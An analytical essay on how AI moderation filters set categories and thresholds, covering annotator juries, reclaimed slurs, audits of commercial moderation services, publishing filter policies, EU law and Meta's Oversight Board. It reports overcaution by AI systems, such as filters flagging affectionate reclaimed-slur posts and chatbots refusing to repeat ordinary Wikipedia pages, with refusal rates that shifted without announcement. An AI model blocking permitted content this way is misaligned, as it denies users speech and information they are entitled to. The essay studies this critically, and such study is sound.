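In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that whoever builds a filter should choose the panel of annotators openly. They started with 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. In 35.9% of cases, two people who rated the same comment disagreed about whether it was toxic. The researchers trained a model to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment.

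The operator chooses the makeup of a jury, typically twelve people, by specifying traits such as gender, race or politics for each seat. The software draws annotators with those traits, predicts their ratings and averages them. It does this for 100 different draws and takes the median result. The operator can also vary the jury's makeup by subject, for example by adding women when a comment is about women.

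The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. In the example above, a jury of eight outsiders and four insiders would be expected to cast seven flags out of twelve, enough to flag the caption. Replacing three of the outsiders with insiders would lower the expected number to five and a half, and the caption would pass.

To see what juries people would choose, Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit and analysed the juries of 16. On average, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members found in the original data. Their verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments, mostly ones on which the original annotators had disagreed more than usual. Some of these differences in verdict may not be due to the juries' composition, because the jury model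 also predicted the original annotators' average rating better than the standard classifier did.

The standard classifier predicted some groups' ratings less accurately than others'. On a scale from 0 to 4, its average error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. The jury model reduced these errors to 0.62 and 0.65.

Critics can object that the method moves the dispute from the verdict to who sits on the jury. The moderators could reserve seats by gender, race and politics but not by religion or disability. A religious forum and a gay forum would probably choose very different juries, which is an advantage if each serves its own members and a problem if one company has to serve both. Gordon and colleagues accept that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist filter, and that a company could use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They want companies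 to publish the composition of their juries and stay responsible for the results.

The jurors are also only predictions, and most of the annotators had rated just 20 comments. Unlike members of a real jury, the jurors don't hear each other's arguments. A jury system has to store sensitive facts about annotators, such as their sexual orientation, and these facts could leak.

A simpler response is to keep every annotator's answer and train the model to predict the spread, for example that 65% of people would flag the caption. This preserves the disagreement, but also any careless answers. Gordon and colleagues object that the percentage doesn't reveal who disagrees or why. The platform still has to show or block the caption, so it must decide how many objections are enough to block it.

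### Disagreement among insiders

Recruiting more insiders as annotators does not easily settle these disputes, because insiders disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested whether insiders agree, using 300 posts, 100 for each of the n-word, the f-word (a slur for gay men) and the b-word (a slur for women). They recruited 21 annotators from communities that have reclaimed these words, with six to nine assigned to each word. The annotators judged how each post used the word and whether a filter should report the post, first supposing that its author was an insider and then an outsider. The researchers published every annotator's answers instead of a majority label.

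On the scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), the annotators' overall agreement was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The highest agreement on any single question was 0.33, on whether a post used the b-word derogatorily.

Some disagreements came from missing context. One person read a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements reflected personal history. A transgender interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged more to gay men who aren't transgender. Spelling and dialect also matter. Another interviewee said that the n-word signals malice more strongly when it ends in "-er" than in "-a", the form that Black speakers more commonly reclaim. A filter that treats the two spellings as one word loses this information.

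The low agreement may partly reflect the study's design. The annotators were few, came from networks of AI researchers and received no training. Clearer guidelines might have increased their agreement. An agreement score can also be near zero when almost everyone gives the same answer, because there is little variation to measure. That may explain the score of -0.06 for whether to report outsiders who use the n-word. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat the majority view of six insiders as the view of a community.

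The study also compared Perspective's scores with the share of annotators who would report each post. For posts containing the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 when annotators assumed the author was an outsider and 0.42 when they assumed the author was an insider. Perspective has no information about the author, and its scores for these posts roughly matched the judgments about outsiders. For posts containing the b-word, its scores were slightly closer to the judgments about insiders.

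A platform could try to work out which users are Black or gay and judge their posts differently. Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance. Users could declare their identity instead, but some would rather keep it private and others would lie.

### Where to set the threshold

Perspective scored all 100 n-word posts at 0.40 or higher. A website with a threshold of 0.3 would have blocked them all, including the affectionate ones. To choose a threshold sensibly, an operator has to weigh the harm of blocking acceptable posts against the harm of allowing abusive ones.

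Let *p* be the probability that a post breaks the rule, *c* the cost of a false positive and *m* the cost of a false negative. If the operator blocks the post, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. If it lets the post through, the expected cost is *pm*. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

*pm* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to *p* > *c*/(*c* + *m*).

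Suppose a school thinks missing an insult is four times as bad as blocking a harmless sentence. Then *c* is 1, *m* is 4 and the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. A forum for disabled adults might hold the opposite view, which gives a threshold of 4/5, or 0.8. If the dance floor caption has a probability of 0.5, the school should block it and the forum should show it. They can use the same rule and model and still reach different verdicts because they disagree about which mistake is worse.

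Human review adds a third option. Suppose a review counts as 0.4 on the school's scale and the reviewer is always right. The school should pass everything below 0.1, block everything above 0.6 and send the rest to the reviewer.

The formula works only if the score is a probability, meaning that about 30% of posts scored 0.3 break the rule. An operator can check this by labelling a few hundred posts, though the result depends on who labels them. A score may instead represent something like the share of annotators who would object, in which case a threshold of 0.2 lets a fifth of them block a post. The formula doesn't justify that threshold, though some people would defend it as protection for minorities.

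Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, scientists should demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

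One objection is that scientists can report the probability and leave the decision to someone else. OpenAI does something similar when it gives developers scores and tells them to apply their own policy. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. This reply is not very persuasive for filters, because a school can judge the harm of blocking its pupils' homework better than OpenAI can. But OpenAI also returns a true-or-false flag, and a developer who relies on it adopts OpenAI's view of how harmful such mistakes are.

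In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Her argument rests partly on how advisers have to communicate their results. Filter makers face a similar constraint if their customers want a yes-or-no answer.

Annotators also face the trade-off, before anyone calculates a score. An annotator who can't tell whether a caption is a joke has to consider which mistake would be worse. If the guidelines say "when in doubt, mark it unsafe", the labels already favour blocking. An operator who then chooses a low threshold out of caution counts the same concern twice.

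Some people will reject the whole calculation because the two errors harm different people. A false positive harms the woman with the dance floor video, while a false negative harms whoever reads a real insult. Someone who regards free expression as a right may deny that a platform can silence one person to spare several others some distress. People who see protection from abuse as a right may object just as strongly to trading it for a smoother conversation. An operator still has to set a threshold, but it can at least publish the relative weight it gave each error.

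### Nine systems and 300 posts

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) is the most direct test so far of how filters handle reclaimed slurs. It tested nine systems on the 300 posts from the earlier study. Four were built for moderation: OpenAI's service, Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard, from the research institute AllenAI. Four were general-purpose language models related to them: GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat. The ninth was Perspective, which is being retired. The researchers compared each system's verdict with the majority judgment of at least five annotators from the relevant community on whether the slur was reclaimed.

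The systems scored between -0.10 and 0.30 over all the posts on Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement, where 0 means chance. They did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly every score was below zero and the highest, from Llama 3, was 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's service did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

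WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, and was right 37% of the time. Systems built for moderation had no consistent advantage. For example, ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, but WildGuard did worse than WildChat.

The added definitions described reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or group identity, and derogatory use as disparaging. They helped GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and OpenAI's service recognise reclaimed uses but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse at it. Models had described some uses of the b-word as playful or affectionate when the prompt didn't include the definitions. With the definitions, their explanations for all three slurs mostly repeated the prompt's vocabulary, even when the verdict was "derogatory".

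The researchers added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.45 to 0.64 for reclaimed uses. But the sentence lowered the model's estimated probability of a violation for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the reductions were 0.15 and 0.13, so the sentence had much the same effect there as raising the threshold. Even when an operator can edit a filter's policy, the model may not apply the distinction in the new wording.

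The study may make the systems look worse than they are. The annotators barely agreed about which uses were reclaimed, so the majority label is unstable. The researchers also counted every use that wasn't reclaimed as derogatory. In the earlier study, some annotators noticed that the f-word sometimes meant a cigarette and the b-word sometimes meant a dog. A model that correctly classified such a post as not insulting could be marked wrong.

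The annotators and the models didn't always answer the same question. The annotators had to assume that the author was an insider, but the basic prompt left out that instruction. The longer prompt included it, so some of the improvement may have come from the instruction rather than the definitions.

The researchers also had to convert different kinds of output into the labels "reclaimed" and "derogatory". They treated any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard 3 as "derogatory", although a post can use a slur with pride and still threaten someone. WildGuard is designed mainly to judge requests to chatbots rather than tweets. Its result is a good reason not to use it on social media posts, but, as Chance and Chang acknowledge, doesn't show that it fails at its intended job.

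The study reports written explanations from OpenAI's moderation service, but OpenAI's guide describes a service that returns scores and flags, so it's unclear what produced the explanations. The study also classes Llama Guard 3 as a system that prompts can't steer, although Llama Guard models receive their categories as text. The researchers didn't report trying an edited definition of hate.

The general-purpose models are also several generations old, so the study doesn't show how the best current models would do. Its evidence about Llama Guard 3 is more useful, because developers can still download that model. Llama Guard 3 flagged posts with the f-word and the n-word at high rates even when the annotators considered them reclaimed, nearly always under the hate category. Meta's definition of hate covers only text that demeans or dehumanises people, which a greeting between two Black friends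 doesn't do.

### Five commercial services in 2024

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues ran a much larger audit, sending more than five million queries to the moderation services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and to Perspective. Google's model was from March 2023 and OpenAI's from August 2023, while the other companies didn't disclose a date. The results are therefore out of date, but they show how errors can vary with the group a text is about.

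The table gives results for one collection of mostly machine-written texts, many of them hateful without using slurs. Each figure is roughly how often a service gave a hateful text a higher score than a harmless one, so guessing would produce 50%. Half the texts used for each figure were about the group, and the rest were a general sample.

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
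|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 86% | 76% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| Black people | 68% | 66% | 66% | 87% | 75% |
| Jews | 77% | 49% | 64% | 86% | 81% |
| Muslims | 75% | 50% | 61% | 85% | 86% |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 69% | 57% | 49% | 86% | 73% |

OpenAI's service worked about equally well for every group in the table, while Google's did no better than chance on texts about Jews and Muslims. Of 400 texts about Jews, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385.

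Some errors came from the threshold more than from the model. On the same collection, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones, but it ranked a hateful text above a harmless one 82.9% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts while wrongly flagging some additional harmless ones.

In the audit's word-swap test, replacing the majority-group term with "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average. That increase could put a harmless sentence over one service's threshold but not another's, which fits the wide differences Fasching and Lelkes found between systems.

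Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives to see what had gone wrong. Reclaimed slurs accounted for 10% of OpenAI's, 6% of Amazon's, 4% of Microsoft's and none of Google's or Perspective's. Dialect, such as African American English, accounted for 5% to 7% of the errors in four services and 1% in Google's. These figures don't show how often each service blocked such speech. Google's share may be low because its service made so many other mistakes, such as flagging plain descriptions of a group.

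The readers also disagreed with some of the original labels, judging that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives and 10% of OpenAI's were hateful. If their labels had been used instead, both services would have had lower error rates without any change to the software.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard has a third label between "safe" and "unsafe", called "controversial". Its makers define it as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which people may disagree across different applications. Although this definition mentions disagreement, the label didn't come from asking people whether they disagreed.

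The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how the team produced it. They had noticed that a model's strictness depends on the mix of its training examples. When they doubled the share of safe examples, the model became more permissive and passed some borderline texts that it had previously called unsafe. They used this effect to look for borderline cases:

1. They split the training data into two halves.
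2. On the first half, they trained a strict model and a loose one by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples.
3. They ran both models on the second half and marked a text as controversial if the models disagreed.
4. They swapped the halves and did the same again.

Afterwards, they used a larger model to correct errors in the labels. (The report contradicts itself about the recipe. It says that extra safe examples make a model permissive, then says that the strict model was the one with extra safe examples.)

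"Controversial" therefore marks texts whose verdict changes with the training mix. People will argue about some of these texts, such as a crude joke about a church. Others may be badly written or unlike anything in the training data. A text that strongly divides people can also lack the label, because two models trained on the same annotators' answers may give it the same verdict.

The label lets an operator choose between a strict mode, which blocks controversial texts, and a loose mode, which passes them. Neither mode is better on every test. On Aegis, a set of prompts from NVIDIA, the largest version had an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The team's headline average of 90.0 for English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each test. An operator can't know in advance which mode will do better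 unless it has labelled examples of its own.

A filter team that wants to mark disagreement between people could use the answers it has already collected. For example, it could label a text as disputed when 30% to 70% of a reasonably large panel flags it. The dance floor caption would then typically count as disputed with either of the panels described earlier, and the platform could send it to a person who can watch the video.

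## Publishing a filter's categories

A platform can choose its annotators and its threshold with great care and still keep all of this to itself. The woman with the dance floor video would then learn only that her caption broke a rule about hate. To see the value judgments behind that verdict, she or someone acting for her would need eight things:

- *Definitions* detailed enough to show whether the rule goes by intention, reception or ranking.
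- *Protected groups*, including any that the company considered and left out.
- *Exceptions*, for example for quotation or reclaimed slurs.
- *Examples near the line*, on both sides of it. "Catholics are vermin" is too easy to be informative.
- *Annotator guidelines*, with who the annotators were, how often they disagreed and what they did when in doubt.
- *Thresholds*, with the error rates they produce.
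- *Version history*, with dates and the number of verdicts that changed on a fixed set of texts.
- *Reasons* for the main choices, including the alternatives the company rejected.

A company that has to write down the rejected alternatives will also find out whether it considered any.

### A sample entry

The form below shows how a fictional newspaper might describe one category of the filter on its writing assistant. The figures are invented, and another newspaper could fill in the same form very differently.

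| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category | Demeaning speech about a group |
| Definition | Text that places people below others because of a protected trait, whatever the writer meant |
| Protected traits | Race, ethnicity, nationality, caste, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability |
| Considered and left out | Political opinion, occupation |
| Exceptions | Quotation in news, history or criticism; reclaimed slurs, if the text shows that the writer belongs to the group |
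| Allowed, but close | "The Church expects its members to believe what it tells them." |
| Blocked, but close | "Nobody who still goes to Mass can think for himself." |
| Labelling | Five annotators per text, majority verdict. They split three to two on 22% of texts. When in doubt, they allowed the text. |
| Threshold | 0.75, because we consider it three times as bad to block an acceptable sentence as to miss a demeaning one |
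| Errors | On 1,000 test texts, the filter blocked 3% of those it should allow and missed 21% of those it should block |
| Rejected: a definition by intention | We can't tell from a draft what its writer means. Our choice will block some sincere criticism of religion. |
| Rejected: protecting political opinion | Our columnists need to mock parties. Our choice leaves people open to contempt for their politics. |
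| Version | 1.3, November 2026. We added caste, and 14 of the 1,000 verdicts changed. |

The Catholic reader and the columnist's defender could each object to something specific here. The columnist's defender might accept the definition but argue that a newspaper worried about blocking good sentences should set its threshold at 0.9. The two rows of rejected alternatives are probably the hardest for a company to write, because it has to admit what the losing side loses.

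### What three makers publish

OpenAI publishes short category definitions and gives developers the scores. Its guide to the moderation service contains few examples, no guidelines for annotators and no thresholds for the true-or-false flags. OpenAI warns developers about upgrades, but their records may not show when one happened. The guide's sample result gives the model's name as "omni-moderation-latest", which stays the same when the underlying model changes.

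AILuminate tests chatbots rather than filtering them, but it has many of the same parts as a filter. MLCommons publishes its definitions, its exceptions and its guidance to annotators, who tend to mark truly ambiguous content as benign. It doesn't reveal which models judge the chatbots' answers, what data it trained them on or how it combines their verdicts. Ghosh and colleagues give a good reason for withholding these details. A company that had the evaluator could use it as a filter on its own chatbot and get a perfect score without being perfectly safe.

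This secrecy matters because the evaluator errs toward strictness and the annotators toward leniency, so someone who read only the annotators' guidance would expect a more lenient test. The evaluator's makers designed it to miss as few violations as possible, and as a result it wrongly marks many acceptable answers as violations. Ghosh and colleagues do disclose this bias, which shows that a company can describe how a confidential component behaves without releasing it.

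*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that makes three yes-or-no classifications: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the chatbot refused. Its output doesn't include a category, so a writer can't tell whether an insult or a private address triggered the filter. Categories still influenced the filter, because the team used 13 of them to generate harmful prompts for its training data.

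WildGuard is the most open of the three in another respect, because its makers released both the model and its training set of 86,759 items. A critic can search the set for "Catholic" and read the label on each matching text. For 1,888 prompts from real conversations, the team used labels from OpenAI's moderation service rather than its own.

### Rules written as prompts

Written-policy classifiers such as gpt-oss-safeguard seem to make publication much easier, because a company can publish the same text the model is given. The developer can also use the model's written reasoning to find which clause caused a surprising verdict.

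However, the model still has to interpret the text. In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify tested how much the wording matters, using 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had sorted by which rule, if any, each one broke. They gave the same policy in different styles to GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model. The model was most accurate with a version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with the wordiest version. Its accuracy was almost the same with a concise version (79.0%) and one with altered punctuation (78.9%), but its verdicts on some requests differed between the two.

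To publish its rule, a company therefore needs to publish the exact text of its prompt, including the punctuation, rather than a summary. Palla and colleagues also point out that when a verdict is wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the cause is the policy's language, the model's reading of it, or both. They propose a "prompt genealogy", a version history that records every change to the prompt and the reason for it. They worry that documenting every small edit would be a burden, but a company could run each new version on a fixed set of texts and explain only the edits that change verdicts.

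Publishing a filter's exact prompt may reveal only part of the rule it applies. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which instructions from the model's developer take priority over those of the company using the model. A forum could publish its whole policy and still not know what the developer's instructions add to it.

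OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is modelled, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments. If a policy doesn't define "demean", the model's interpretation of the word may partly reflect theirs. In areas such as self-harm, OpenAI also uses small, fast classifiers to select texts for Safety Reasoner to examine. Safety Reasoner doesn't apply the written policy to texts that these classifiers miss, so a company with such an arrangement should describe both stages.

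Editing a prompt can change a filter's verdicts, as Chance and Chang found with ShieldGemma, but a model's limits can also lead policy writers to change the rules. Palla and colleagues fear that policy writers will come to prefer rules that models apply well, even when those rules fit the purpose less well. The fictional newspaper might drop its exception for reclaimed slurs because the model keeps misapplying it. Unless the version history gave that reason, readers who saw the stricter policy would assume that the editors had changed their minds about slurs.

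### The end of Perspective

Perspective is the older kind of filter, with one definition trained into the model for everybody. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, says in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will end on 31 December 2026. It explains that AI has advanced and that "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service.

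Perspective's history shows that publishing a definition isn't enough, because annotators may apply a different one. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion, but annotators could mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. They could therefore label a rude remark toxic even if it was unlikely to make anyone leave, although it would not be toxic by the published definition.

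Jigsaw also retrained the model without numbering the versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) notes that Jigsaw announced some changes in an online group but warned that it couldn't announce every update. Hartmann and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A ranking of 37 language models by toxicity also changed, although the models' answers were the same.

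After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to repeat such a check. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text and want Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines. They also doubt that newer filters solve the problem. With Llama Guard or ShieldGemma, whoever writes the prompt chooses the definition, and they see no sign that people keep track of prompts more carefully than Jigsaw kept track of models.

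Jigsaw was more open than most of its rivals. It published training data and its own tests for bias, including one showing that its model, Perspective, scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues caution that this openness is one reason Perspective's failures are so well documented, and that closed tools may be worse. Companies could wrongly conclude that they should publish less, since the tools with the least public information also attract the least detailed criticism.

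### Watching for unannounced changes

If a company doesn't publish its changes, outsiders can try to detect them by repeatedly giving the system the same texts. Dai, Lurie and colleagues describe a tool they built for this, AI Watchman, in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, such as gun policy and religion in China, and used the same version of each page throughout. About every two weeks in the summer of 2025, they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek, all since superseded, to repeat the pages, and counted the refusals. They also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation service every week.

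GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The moderation service flagged 2.4%, mostly for violence. One flagged text, a biographical account of Joe Biden's family, described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter.

Some refusal rates changed without an announcement from OpenAI. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against distributors of abortion pills. Dai and colleagues stress that they can't tell whether a policy change, a technical update or chance caused the changes.

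The percentages also make these changes sound bigger than they were. The rise on abortion came from two pages, and the rise on Israel would be about four, assuming about ten pages per topic. To see how much chance mattered, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 100 times to repeat each of several pages. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12, and it never refused a page on skilled workers. But it refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, after never refusing it in the regular runs. A single request every two weeks therefore doesn't reliably show how the model treats pages it refuses only some of the time. The repeats also came after the rise, so they can't show how often the model would have refused the same pages a month earlier.

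The moderation service was the only separate output filter in the study, and it stayed constant between OpenAI's public updates. At least for that summer, the vague label on its results seems not to have hidden any unannounced changes.

Monitoring is also expensive. Dai and colleagues estimate that weekly runs would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year in fees, and that repeating the requests enough to measure chance variation could multiply this by a hundred. A company can keep a dated list of its own changes for far less, but outside monitoring would still be useful to check whether the list was complete.

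### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires some disclosure. Article 14 requires online services that carry users' content to explain in their terms, in plain language, how they restrict it and what tools they use, including algorithms and human review. Article 17 requires a service that stores users' content to give a user reasons when it removes or demotes a post. The service must name the law or rule it applied, explain why the post breaks it, disclose any use of automation and tell the user how to challenge the decision. Under Article 15, all but the smallest companies must also publish regular reports that include indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is.

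In the EU, the woman with the dance floor video would therefore be entitled to know which rule her caption broke and whether software made the decision. These articles don't entitle her to the caption's score, the threshold, the annotators' guidelines or the alternatives the company rejected. The accuracy figures may not help her either, because a company that measures accuracy against a rule without the exception she needs will count removing her caption as correct.

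The Act only partly covers chatbots. The duty to give reasons applies to content that users provide, while a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model. If a filter blocks the museum's caption before the assistant displays it, the company probably doesn't have to give the museum an explanation under Article 17. A social network would have to give one if it removed the caption after the museum posted it there. Some chatbots are harder to classify, such as those that search the web, which may count as search engines, and those that let users publish characters or conversations.

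### Objections to publication

The most common objection is that publication helps people evade the filter. Neumann and colleagues note that volunteer moderators may keep their prompts private for this reason. The objection is strong for word lists, because anyone who knows a word is listed can misspell it. It is also strong for exact thresholds, secret test questions and borderline examples in categories such as weapons, where an example that barely passes could itself be dangerous.

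The case for secrecy is much weaker for definitions, protected groups and reasons. If a writer learns that a newspaper protects religion and rewrites an insult as an argument, the rule has served its purpose. Some people will exploit the details, as Facebook's subset rule allowed. But they can usually find such gaps by trial and error, while the people harmed may never learn that the gaps exist. For the parts that have to stay secret, a company could publish a description, such as the subjects a word list covers and the number of entries on each, and let an independent auditor read the full list.

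Publication can also invite political pressure. A list of protected groups gives a minister, an advertiser or a campaign something specific to attack, and a record of rejected alternatives shows them what to demand instead. In July 2026 EFF, an American digital rights group, advised companies to be transparent about their use of automation and urged policymakers not to dictate design choices to favour or disfavour particular expression. A company that publishes its categories has no guarantee that governments will follow that advice.

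This objection is strongest for the protected list and the reasons. Employees who expect hostile readers will also write reasons that nobody could quote against them, and such reasons usually explain nothing. But secrecy doesn't prevent pressure. It mainly helps those who already have private access to the company and leaves everyone else guessing. When GPT-5 began refusing pages on abortion in the week of the Texas vote, a published history of changes could have shown whether the timing was a coincidence.

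Publishing a filter's categories can be useful even if, as the last objection holds, hardly anyone reads them. Most users won't, and they are especially unlikely to read the numbers. A threshold of 0.75 is meaningless without the error rates, and most people can't interpret the model's weights. But a single researcher decoded much of Copilot's word list, and thousands of developers could then learn why their suggestions might have stopped. Companies that choose a filter for their own products also have a practical reason to read the definitions, since they will be answering the complaints.

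The objection does suggest that a company should put the most useful part of its policy where people will see it. The woman with the dance floor video would get less help from ten pages of policy than from one sentence in the removal notice: "We block this word unless the post shows that you are talking about yourself or your own group." She would know at once what the filter had missed and what to write in an appeal.

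## Contesting and revising the categories

Suppose the woman with the dance floor video wants to complain. If the platform makes an exception for reclaimed slurs, she can appeal the verdict by saying that the exception covers her caption and the filter misread it. She is then accepting the rule and asking someone to apply it again. If the platform has no such exception, she can challenge the category itself by asking the company to change the rule for everybody.

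An appeal and a challenge to the rule need different evidence. For an appeal, a reviewer has to watch one video. For a challenge, the company has to consider thousands of posts and hear from other people with a stake in the result, including disabled users who never want to see the word "cripples". An appeal also can't replace a challenge, because if the rule bans the word outright, a careful reviewer will reject the user's appeal and the company will record the rejection as a correct decision.

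### Where users can complain

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must handle users' complaints, and a user who is still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body. Courthouse News reports that one of these, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, of which over 12,000 qualified for review. The dispute bodies can't impose a binding settlement. The complaints concern what a platform did in a particular case, and users can't use the procedure to ask for a different definition of hate.

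Even when users appeal, a person may not review their complaint. Verfassungsblog (2024) points out that the Act's preamble subjects complaint "systems" to human review, which may mean that staff must supervise the system as a whole but need not examine every complaint. EFF wants human moderators to promptly decide appeals against wrongful removal. Its eight recommendations also cover audits and transparency, but none would let users challenge a rule.

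### What the Oversight Board can decide

The Oversight Board comes closer, because it can comment on Meta's rules as well as on individual posts. Its bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025) give the two kinds of comment very different force.

A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals has 15 days to ask the Board to review a post. If the Board takes the case, a panel of five applies Meta's policies and values and aims to decide within 90 days. Meta must carry out the decision within seven days unless doing so could break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it has the capacity.

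The Board can only recommend that Meta change a rule. Meta has 60 days to answer in public and may refuse. The Board can also write a longer policy advisory opinion, as it did on "shaheed", but the bylaws provide for these only at Meta's request. The woman could therefore get her video back while the rule stayed the same and Meta kept removing other people's posts under it.

The Board partly gets around this by choosing cases that call a rule into question. According to Reuters' *Meta's oversight board seeks public comments on hate speech moderation* (2024), the Board used two posts about immigration to ask whether Meta was right to protect migrants only from the most severe attacks. Meta's rule still protects them only from those attacks.

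Meta often takes the Board's advice, though it is free to ignore it. It had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, and MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* puts the share it implemented at about 75%. But a clearer removal notice counts the same as a new protected group in that figure, so it doesn't show how often Meta changes a disputed category. For instance, Meta ended its blanket ban on calling people on its list "shaheed", but hasn't removed the word "transgenderism" from its policy.

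Meta can also change its categories without consulting the Board. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects First Policy Advisory Opinion Request to Review* (2021) describes the usual process, which includes a Policy Forum where outside experts discuss proposed changes. Meta publishes the forum's minutes. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that Meta loosened its hate policy in January 2025 and that the Board responded three months later with 17 recommendations. The Board said that Meta had announced the changes hastily and departed from its regular procedure.

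Meta funds the Board and appoints the trustees who manage the money. The latest payment, which secures the Board's work through 2028, goes into an irrevocable trust, according to Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, so Meta can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes. It can still decide how much to give next time. It can also rewrite the bylaws on users' appeals if it consults the Board and the trustees consent. So far the Board's powers have grown. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025) reported plans for a pilot in which the Board would review penalties against accounts, which are also verdicts.

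On 1 October 2026 the Board opened a consultation on using language models to moderate social media. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) promises guidance for the whole industry, drawing partly on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The Board asks for comments on six topics:

- how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers
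- when a system should send a post to a person
- how models can use context without bias or invented facts
- languages with little training data, and images, video and audio
- transparency towards users, including appeals
- testing and audits

None of these addresses who should set the categories that the models apply. CyberWell's (2026) comment is also mostly about enforcement. It discusses coded language, such as a juice box emoji that stands for Jews because the words sound alike, and lax treatment of hateful accounts with many followers. Solving these problems would only make Meta better at applying its existing definitions.

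### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI systems to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It said the new systems would work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as rulings on appeals against the loss of an account. Meta also said its Community Standards weren't changing, but even if the text stays the same, a new model can apply it differently.

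Meta switched quickly to AI moderation. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, says that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests. Meta planned to raise the share to nine in ten for some types of content by the end of 2026. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the switch should save Meta billions of dollars a year, though Meta says its motive is quality. EFF acknowledges that automation can also spare moderators from looking at horrific material for little pay.

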